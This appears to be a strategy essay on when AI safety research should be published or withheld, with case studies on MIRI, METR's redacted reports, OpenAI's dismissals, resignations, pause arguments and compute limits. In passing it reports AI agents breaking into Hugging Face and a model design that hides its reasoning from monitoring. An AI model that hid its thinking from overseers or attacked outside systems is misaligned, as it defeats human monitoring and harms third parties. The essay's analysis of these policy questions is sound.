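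1. List who would use the paper in each field. Shevlane and Dafoe advise looking at the whole line of research that a paper belongs to, since later work often removes the weakness that made the first version seem harmless.
2. Estimate how much time each group would save, and multiply by the chance that the idea works. An untested idea from an unknown researcher will probably save capabilities researchers nothing.
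3. Check for bias in both directions. *The Security Mindset* describes people who think an idea is important while they work on it and unimportant when they want to publish it. In a reply to Byrnes under *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, the essay's writer, 307th, describes the opposite mistake, in which fear makes an uncertain harm seem likelier than an equally uncertain benefit.
4. Compare the ratio with R, then with R ÷ C. If both comparisons favour publishing, publish.
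5. If they disagree, look for a version that keeps most of the benefit to alignment. The researcher could leave out the code, remove one finding, share the paper with a few groups or wait until someone else publishes the risky part.
6. If it's still close, ask an experienced researcher who has no stake in the paper. A newcomer with a first project should normally skip all this and publish.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interpretability team has found a way to detect hidden goals in a model and, by accident, a trick that makes training more stable. The detection method would save 40 alignment researchers three months each, or 10 researcher-years. The trick would save 2,000 capabilities researchers a week each, or about 38 researcher-years. The ratio of capabilities time saved to alignment time saved is 3.8, well below an R of 23, so the team should publish if only alignment research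 counts. With C at 10, the limit falls to 2.3, and the team should withhold the paper.

If the team withholds the trick, and the detection method alone would save 100 capabilities researchers a week each, the total saving is about 2 researcher-years and the ratio falls to 0.2. The team can then publish the method on either assumption.

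## Testing the calculation on research that was withheld

AI researchers and companies have been withholding work for years, so the break-even formula can be compared with real cases. For each case, it helps to know who withheld what, from whom and why, and how much that slowed capabilities and alignment research. The reasons are usually on record, but the size of the slowdown almost never is.

### MIRI's private research

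MIRI, the Berkeley nonprofit where Nate Soares works, announced in November 2018 that most of its results would stay private unless someone explicitly decided to release them (MIRI, 2018). The year before, it had begun a new research programme in which staff wrote software to test their ideas about how optimisation works. They hoped to find an alternative to the usual way of training neural networks, one that people could understand and steer from the start. MIRI called its wider aim deconfusion, which means understanding a subject well enough to stop talking nonsense about it, as mathematicians eventually did with infinity.

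MIRI couldn't tell whether success in alignment theory would also help capabilities. The theory might turn out like interval arithmetic, which gives every number a lower and an upper limit so that the user knows how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want to spread a theory like that as widely as possible. Or the theory might turn out like probability theory, which can't pick out pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of the methods that can. In that case, a published insight might speed up capabilities five or ten years later, in a way nobody had foreseen.

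More surprisingly, MIRI expected secrecy to speed up its own research. Staff who might have to publish had been avoiding ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where they knew nothing would get out. MIRI also expected them to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, who had little use for them. For example, machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

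MIRI expected that withholding research would make hiring and fundraising harder and reduce feedback from outsiders, and that keeping secrets would take effort. It called these drawbacks substantial and expected to face most of them in full, but still predicted a significant net speed-up.

If that prediction was right, d (the share by which withholding slows alignment) was negative inside MIRI, and secrecy was worthwhile there even if it prevented no spillover. But the formula's d covers the whole field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of the world's 150 alignment researchers work at MIRI and that secrecy makes them 20% more productive. The field gains the equivalent of three researchers. If reading MIRI's work would have made the other 135 more than about 2.2% more productive, the field loses overall. MIRI wasn't very worried about this loss, because most people who read its papers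 seemed to misunderstand their purpose.

In late 2020, MIRI said the programme had largely failed, because neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. In early 2024, the institute put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, since it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. This nearly reversed its position in 2018, when it had insisted that its aim was research and not outreach.

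One person who worked at MIRI later called the secrecy "overly cautious". The outcome partly supports this, because research that didn't produce a theory of alignment probably contained little that would have helped anyone build AGI. But MIRI feared what would follow if the research succeeded, and in 2018 nobody knew that it wouldn't.

The failure doesn't show that secrecy was to blame, either. Ambitious theory usually fails, and MIRI's earlier public work hadn't solved alignment. Outside critics might have spotted the flaw in 2018 and saved two years, or they might have taken up the staff's time with arguments. The clearest loss is that somebody who tries a similar approach today can't find out how this one went wrong, because most of the technical detail seems to have stayed private.

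### Interpretability researchers mostly chose to publish

Interpretability researchers had a similar argument in spring 2023. Soares wanted some of their work kept private because he feared it would help capabilities first. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to run Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan wrote a post asking whether people should publish such research at all. They concluded that there was no general answer, but recommended publishing work widely if it had little use in capabilities and otherwise showing it first to a few trusted people and organisations.

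Conjecture, a London start-up then doing interpretability research, had already adopted a written policy like this in 2022. It sorted information into secret (for named individuals), private (for a defined group) and public. Sorting hinders alignment research less than secrecy by default, because trusted colleagues can still read and criticise the work. But it requires someone to guess early on how a result might be used, and MIRI thought people couldn't do that.

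The field has since moved toward openness. Google DeepMind released a large set of interpretability tools for its Gemma models in 2024, and Anthropic released code for tracing a model's internal steps in 2025. By 2026, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* showed, some researchers considered improving performance one of the field's aims, although in 2023 a likely performance gain had been a reason to hesitate before publishing.

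Someone may still be withholding an important result, but outsiders can't tell a group that keeps its secrets well from one with nothing to publish. It's a little easier to check whether openness did the harm people feared. H3, the language model whose designers drew on interpretability work, is still the best-documented case, and the low estimates of k for it suggest that the researchers who published were probably right to do so. The evidence is incomplete, though, because a lab that uses a published finding in a secret training method has no reason to announce it.

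### What the frontier labs stopped publishing

Frontier labs have withheld far more than MIRI did, mostly to stay ahead of one another. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network) and described its training data. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the design, the hardware and the amount of computing power, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. Anthropic said the same year that it generally didn't publish capabilities work because it didn't want to speed up progress. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

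There seems to be no good count of the papers that labs withhold, so any estimate of how much they withhold is a matter of judgement. Withholding has clearly affected capabilities work more than safety work, as the labs' commercial motives would suggest. Labs still publish long safety reports with their main models, even when some findings are unflattering, as with GPT-6 Astra.

Even so, AI companies have reportedly discouraged or blocked some safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine. A former DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that managers had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like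 an attack on a rival, though someone close to DeepMind said it doesn't block papers on security flaws.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, gives a rough idea of how long commercial secrecy delays a rival. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, the company hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, and said little about the training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with readable reasoning and a paper on how it was trained. Secrecy may have caused only part of the four-month gap. DeepSeek could have done much of the work before o1 appeared, and it would have needed time to train its own model even if it had known OpenAI's method.

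Alignment researchers outside the labs had to wait too. For the first couple of months after o1 came out, they had almost no raw reasoning from comparable models to study, and monitoring that reasoning has since become one of the main ways to catch misbehaviour. Unlike a rival lab, a university group can't experiment on its own unreleased models or hire people who know the secret. I'd guess that a secret of this kind delays outside alignment researchers at least as long as it delays the leading rivals. Alignment researchers at the lab that holds the secret lose nothing, so the total loss to alignment depends a lot on how many alignment researchers work there.

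### The evidence missing from METR's report

In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and gave the company a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, METR could respond only by disclosing how much access it had been given, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether the findings relied on the redacted material, which they did.

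METR had seen records of how efficient Anthropic's training had become, how much computing power different areas used, and which staff deserved credit for progress. Anthropic withheld a few items even from METR, and the interviews left out some sensitive topics. The public version relies mainly on an index of test scores and omits, among other things, the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. Infobae reports that METR conceded the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

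In a statement that ETV Bharat reprints, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were withheld because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is a good one by the test for a single paper, which compares the time a publication would save each field. An account of what makes capabilities research faster would save capabilities researchers a great deal of time and alignment researchers very little, so the ratio of the first saving to the second probably exceeds R on most estimates. Without that account, alignment researchers mainly lose a better idea of how long they have left, which governments lose too.

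But a company preparing to sell its shares to the public would want to remove the same pages for commercial reasons alone, so we can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more. Anthropic's response to a request from someone who doesn't build AI is more revealing. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee on business and science in Britain's House of Commons, wrote to the company on 27 November about the redactions and asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026).

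Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. MPs won't be training a model, so giving them a copy could help rivals only if it leaked. That's a real risk with any committee, though METR's staff already know what is in the report.

Some redactions mislead readers more than others. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found its redactions justified on balance. A year later, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and said the public one understated how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anyone who used the public version to estimate how much time was left for alignment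 research would probably have been too optimistic.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the dispute was over what safety researchers could share with an outside evaluator. The company fired three of them, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

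Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper that urged companies to keep models' written reasoning available for monitoring. In summer 2026, Balesni argued inside OpenAI that companies should agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. Balesni also shared the proposal, minus company secrets, with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and says OpenAI had authorised the conversation. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help, so Korbak was also in touch with him, through OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

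On 1 September, the news site *The Information* reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, according to Balesni, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

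OpenAI's research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement in which they said the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They also said that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specifics.

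All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to *The Information*. They say they were given different reasons. Korbak says a manager told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Balesni says the reason given was talking too much to outside safety groups, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. Korbak believes the real cause was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents, and Balesni believes it was that OpenAI put its own near-term interests before safety.

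Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI says it has evidence but won't publish it, and the three researchers say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about messaging, and OpenAI may have punished them more harshly because of what they had been arguing for.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three wrote that the dismissals were chilling the company's open culture. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues had become afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worries staff will be too frightened to be frank with auditors. OpenAI's leaders reply that the company has spirited debates about safety every day.

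Nobody seems to have measured the effect, and the reports of it come from people in a dispute with the company. Current staff had not commented publicly when thezvi surveyed the reactions in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Their silence could reflect fear or just the usual reluctance to discuss a personnel matter. Restrictive contracts and financial pressures also discourage people from speaking up. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that former employees of AI companies described both to Byrne's committee.

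If the fear is real, it affects alignment research more than capabilities research. Someone who tunes training runs rarely needs to call an outside evaluator, but for some safety researchers it's part of the job. Suppose a fifth of a safety team's output depends on outside contact and fear halves that contact. The safety team would then lose 10% of its output, while a team that tunes training runs would lose almost nothing.

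The design that OpenAI withheld may still be worth keeping secret. If letting a model think without writing down its thoughts makes it more capable, publishing the design would help other labs copy it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he is concerned about setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Alignment researchers need to know that such a design exists and how it affects monitoring, and OpenAI could tell them most of that without explaining how to build it.

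Labs are trying arrangements of this kind. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's, with exceptions that include model architectures. The fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the case to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. OpenAI can remove confidential information from what the assessors publish, so they may learn much that other alignment researchers never see.

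### Dating withheld results

Nobody can observe how much progress would have followed if MIRI had published its work in 2018. Comparing the years before and after a policy doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. MIRI changed its research programme at about the same time as it became more secretive, and AI advanced faster as the labs published less, but mostly for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The known cases are also unrepresentative, since outsiders tend to hear about secrets that leaked or ended in a dispute.

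It is easier to measure how long a secret lasted. A lab could keep dated records of the results it withholds and note when somebody else publishes each one. Suppose it withheld 40 training results, and outsiders published 30 of them within six months and none of the other ten within two years. Keeping the 30 secret delayed rivals by six months at most, so any large delay came from the ten. The lab could do the same for its alignment results and compare how long outsiders took to publish the results in each field.

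Such records would not capture the people who might have joined the field if it had published more, or the mistakes that outsiders had no chance to point out, but they would still be better than what exists now. MIRI could start with the programme it gave up in 2020, by showing the old notes to a few people it trusts and asking them which ideas have since appeared elsewhere.

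## Weighing resignations, pauses and legal limits

307th distinguished three kinds of slowdown based on whom they bind, and resignations, pauses and legal limits are examples of these. The formula for withheld research can be used to compare them. If caution slows alignment by a share d and capabilities by a share s, it helps alignment relative to capabilities when (1 − d) ÷ (1 − s) is above 1.

In the invented example, if worried people in both fields hold back a quarter of their work, the ratio of alignment to capabilities work falls to 0.81 times its starting value (0.8 ÷ 0.9875). If only the worried capabilities researchers hold back, the ratio rises to 1.01 times its starting value.

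### Leaving or refusing a capabilities job

One person's departure usually has a tiny direct effect. If all of the roughly 10,600 non-safety staff at four leading labs worked on capabilities, and one left for good without a replacement, ten years of progress would take about eight hours longer. With a replacement who is 90% as productive, the delay would be about 50 minutes.

Losing a star researcher matters more, because by Price's law the hundred or so most productive people would each account for about 0.5% of output. Losing one adds about 18 days. Stars are also harder to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are in extremely short supply and that some pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

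An employee who leaves may be replaced by someone less worried about the risk, as 307th warned, and can no longer argue with managers. Curi gives examples of what that influence may achieve. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributes the change to what it sees in its own technology, and its executives were also under political pressure. The three dismissals at OpenAI suggest that staff who stay can't count on keeping their influence.

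People who turn down a job at a lab can also influence it if they explain why. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that once a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own recruiting strategy, so he isn't neutral. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates cite a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. These recruits also went to work for another frontier lab, so they slowed capabilities research very little.

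### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He was 27 and had worked at the two companies for three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model and the one that uses the most computing power. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he urged other researchers to demand different conditions and said that slowing the race might require agreements between labs or a temporary ban on some advances.

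More than 100 million people saw the post within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about a million views in two days for Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike and Sharma had worked on safety. If one of 465 alignment researchers leaves for good, the field loses the equivalent of about eight days of its work over ten years. Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue his research, so the field lost much less than that. Coxon's departure did not directly reduce the amount of alignment research.

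Leaving may have made Coxon more credible. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI, but his warning was unlikely to help their value either. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried about what the pressure to race would do later. His post was therefore better evidence of what insiders fear than of past wrongdoing by the company.

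Colleagues who stayed made the warning harder to dismiss. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He said this while keeping his job and continuing his research, which weakens the idea that people have to resign to be heard. But he was replying to a resignation, and he might have had a much smaller audience without it.

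The size of that audience doesn't show that Coxon was right. Lichtenberg points out that American opinion had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so the public was more receptive than when Leike resigned. Lichtenberg also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

Neither company commented at first, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Four days after the post, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The resignation probably wasn't the main cause, since Anthropic had already asked in June for a way to slow AI development collectively. In July, Amodei and more than 1,200 other lab employees signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for doing so, as Fortune (2026) reported. The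 resignation also wasn't one of the two reasons Amodei gave for his September proposal. It may have affected when he published and how quickly his rivals agreed, though he had probably started the essay earlier, given its length.

Coxon accepted that his resignation wouldn't slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. The resignation's value depends almost entirely on its public effect. If his post made a law that delays dangerous AI by a year one percentage point more likely, the expected delay would be about three and a half days, or ten times the eight hours from losing an average researcher. The next resignation will probably get less attention, and most people who leave a lab get none.

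### Belrose's case against a pause

In 2023 Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, argued that a pause would harm alignment research. Before GPT-3 in 2020, she said, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on. They wrote theory and argued about philosophy, and in her view they produced little of use and some misleading ideas. She argued that a pause would confine researchers to weaker models than they would otherwise have. Research would stall, and researchers would keep believing plausible but mistaken ideas because they would have no new evidence to refute them.

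She also thought a pause would fail politically. If some countries didn't join, development would move to them, and progress might be dangerously fast once the pause ended. A worldwide pause would very probably need a global authority to enforce it. She put the chance of tyranny at 30% to 40% if such an effort succeeded, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at only 1% or 2%.

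One critic said Belrose was attacking a proposal nobody had made. He wanted governments to start by monitoring computing power and enforcing existing laws, then negotiate a treaty that would restrict dangerous systems and allow those shown to be safe. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap didn't make the later treaty more likely. Another participant said that no powerful, profitable technology had been successfully banned in 150 years. The critic offered human cloning and CFCs, which are ozone-damaging chemicals, as counterexamples. Neither is closely comparable to AI, because industry could replace CFCs with something more expensive and no country thought it would lose a war without cloning.

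Someone else questioned her evidence that alignment was doing well. RLHF and the similar methods she cited might only teach a model to play a nicer character without changing its goals. The failure of earlier theory wouldn't make the new methods adequate.

Her argument about weak models was good in 2023 but is much less convincing now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that slowing down made little sense then, comparing it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A pause now would leave researchers plenty to study, but it would still keep them from seeing problems that appear only in stronger models.

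The argument about tyranny depends on her low estimate of alignment risk. If a global pause halved a 2% risk of catastrophe, it would prevent one percentage point of risk but, by her lower estimate, add 30 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If both outcomes were equally bad, the pause would break even only if the original risk of catastrophe were 60%. A treaty with inspections might need far less central power, which would lower that threshold. Her point about development moving elsewhere has held up best, since Chinese developers are only months behind the American labs.

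### Carlsmith on buying time

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2026 that safety research needs time even if AI does most or all of it. The speed of automated researchers, which people sometimes hope will remove the need to slow down, also makes each month more valuable. If AI agents do a year's worth of today's alignment research in a month, a two-month delay gives them time for two years' worth.

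Carlsmith doesn't think more restraint is always better. International limits could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Restraint could also let chips and ideas pile up, so that progress is sudden when it resumes. A complete shutdown would make it hard to do the alignment research that the delay was supposed to allow. He wants governments to be able to slow AI if they need to, but he disagrees with people who would give up technical safety work to campaign for restraint.

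He also questions the common view that rivals will always race. In his example, two countries each expect a 50% chance of extinction if they build superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. The table scores his example by counting extinction as 0, a world led by the rival as 40, a shared world as 70 and a world led by one's own side as 100. The scores assume that each side is equally likely to win if both rush.

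| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

A country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival goes slowly or rushes. An agreement to go slowly can therefore hold as long as each side trusts the other to keep it, unlike in the case of the two companies, which both skipped a precaution whatever the other did. But if going slowly still leaves more than about a 29% chance of extinction, rushing is the better choice even against a slow rival. Rushing also looks better to a government that believes there is no danger.

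A company that is ahead of its rivals can slow down alone, but only until they catch up. Anthropic once promised to stop training if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped the pledge in 2026, partly because rivals were "blazing ahead". According to Fudan University, by June Anthropic was calling for a shared mechanism instead and said that a pause by one lab would achieve much less.

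### Amodei's pacing proposal

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei says AI is speeding up its own development and argues that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He wants models to improve more slowly, but he doesn't want to stop training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

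He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

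He ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the first step a "great idea" and promised to take it. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules. OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public until at least 2027 while it worked on safety. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal.

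Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Nvidia sells the chips that labs train on, so it could lose sales in a slowdown, though that doesn't make him wrong. Mark Zuckerberg's position is less clear. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement, but that doesn't commit Zuckerberg to it. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

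President Trump rejected the slowdown, writing on Truth Social that the government already had enormous power over AI companies and that whoever won AI would win. China reacted badly too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so Chinese officials had some reason to read the proposal that way.

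The first step is the furthest along, as both leading labs have begun admitting outside evaluators. Amodei says the voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies in late September advocates similar steps. The United States and China have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but none of these measures limits the pace of development.

### Anthropic's fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei went further and outlined a law. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Amodei also suggests that the law make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

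Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, Parekh reports, during which its staff can use a new model for safety and security work but not for research that makes future models more capable. How much this slows capabilities research depends on how much each model helps. If a lab finishes a new model every four months and each one makes research 30% faster than the last, a 14-day wait cuts capabilities progress by 2.6%, a 60-day wait by 11% and a 90-day wait by 17%. Alignment research would not slow down, so a 90-day wait would give alignment researchers time for about 1.2 times as much work before capabilities reached a given level.

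Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. If it had 119 safety staff, as the outside count estimated in March, and 2,000 people on capabilities, moving 100 would cut its ratio of capabilities to safety staff from about 17:1 to 9:1. A worried capabilities researcher who changes teams this way probably does more for alignment than one who resigns quietly, because the smaller field gains a worker.

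Amodei calls these steps experiments, and Anthropic can end them when it likes. Critics say even his proposed law is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal law should let states go further, but thinks the safety standard Anthropic is aiming for is still woefully inadequate. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. This may help a bill, although Trump could still veto it.

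### When a limit helps alignment

If a limit halved the speed of capabilities research, AI would take twice as long to reach a given level. If the limit also made alignment research 20% slower, perhaps because researchers got new models less often, they would still do 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times as much work before AI reached that level.

The table shows how this changes with the two losses.

| | Capabilities 10% slower | Capabilities 20% slower | Capabilities 50% slower |
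|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment unaffected | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Alignment 20% slower | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Alignment 50% slower | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.0 |

The advantage of slowing capabilities research disappears when alignment research slows by the same share. If capabilities research slows by half, alignment research can slow by up to 50% before the advantage is gone. A limit that slows alignment research by 20% does more harm than good if it slows capabilities research by less than 20%.

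Labs outside the limit can also remove the advantage. Suppose the leading lab is a year from a dangerous level of capability, and the limit stretches that to two years. A foreign rival that is nine months behind and has no limit gets there in 21 months. Alignment researchers then have 21 months at 80% speed instead of 12 at full speed, so they do 1.4 times as much work. If the rival is only three months behind, they have 15 months and do no more work than they would without the limit. Amodei says the American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and a lead of that size would be enough in this example. But if the dangerous level is two years away without the limit, the rival has to be more than six months behind for alignment researchers to gain anything.

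This assumes the rival's speed is fixed. The rival would slow down too if it depends on copying the leader, and would speed up if it hires the leader's frustrated engineers. The rival also has to receive the alignment work and use it.

A temporary limit can also fail if labs catch up once it ends. A limit that halves the speed of capabilities research for two years delays capabilities by one year. Alignment loses 20% of its work over those two years, or about five months' worth, so its net gain is roughly seven months. If labs then use stockpiled chips and ideas to make up more than seven months, alignment would have been better off without the limit.

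### Exempting safety work

A limit on R&D compute could take chips away from alignment researchers too. With the exponents used earlier, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, halving a team's compute cuts its output by 27%. If a law did that to every team, both fields would slow equally and alignment would gain nothing. If the law exempted safety work, alignment researchers would do about 1.37 times as much before AI reached a given level. If they still lost 20% of their output because new models arrived less often, they would do about 1.09 times as much.

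On the same assumptions, the law would have to cut the compute used for capabilities research by 79% to halve its speed. A smaller cut would be enough if AI agents were taking over much of the labour, since agents also need chips. If alignment research relied more on people, it would gain relative to capabilities research even without an exemption. With a compute exponent of 0.25, halving everyone's compute would slow alignment research by only 16%, and the ratio of its speed to that of capabilities research would be 1.15 times what it was before.

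Exempting safety work gives companies a reason to call other work safety. Suppose a lab splits its R&D compute as Anthropic did in July, with 6 units for safety and 94 for everything else, and a law limits everything else to 47. To escape the law entirely, the lab would have to report 53 units of safety work, nearly nine times as much as before, and any inspector would notice. Relabelling only 5 units would be much less risky for the lab. Reported safety work would rise from 6 units to 11, which would look good, and capabilities research would get 52 units instead of 47.

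Embedded evaluators could look for this. Amodei wants them to check a company's practices at the level of "nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If 5 of the 11 units come from mislabelled jobs of similar size, an evaluator who picks five jobs at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one mislabelled job. Recognising that it is mislabelled is harder, because the same work can improve both alignment and capabilities. For example, training a coding model to admit when its program fails a test makes it more honest, and probably also makes it a better programmer.

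A law could count such doubtful jobs as capabilities work, as Westover and Sheffield prefer, but some useful alignment research would lose its exemption. It could instead exempt a fixed amount of compute, say twice what the lab previously used for safety. That would limit the cheating to 6 units in this example, though it would also limit honest growth in safety research. Another option is to make labs share the results of exempt work with their competitors unless there is a security reason not to. A lab would then have less reason to relabel a valuable training method as safety work, because its rivals would get it too.

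Anthropic's 14-day wait is easier to monitor in one respect, because records can show which teams used the new model. It is harder to tell from those records what the work was for. For example, a safety researcher who uses the model to fix an unstable training run may also improve the next model.
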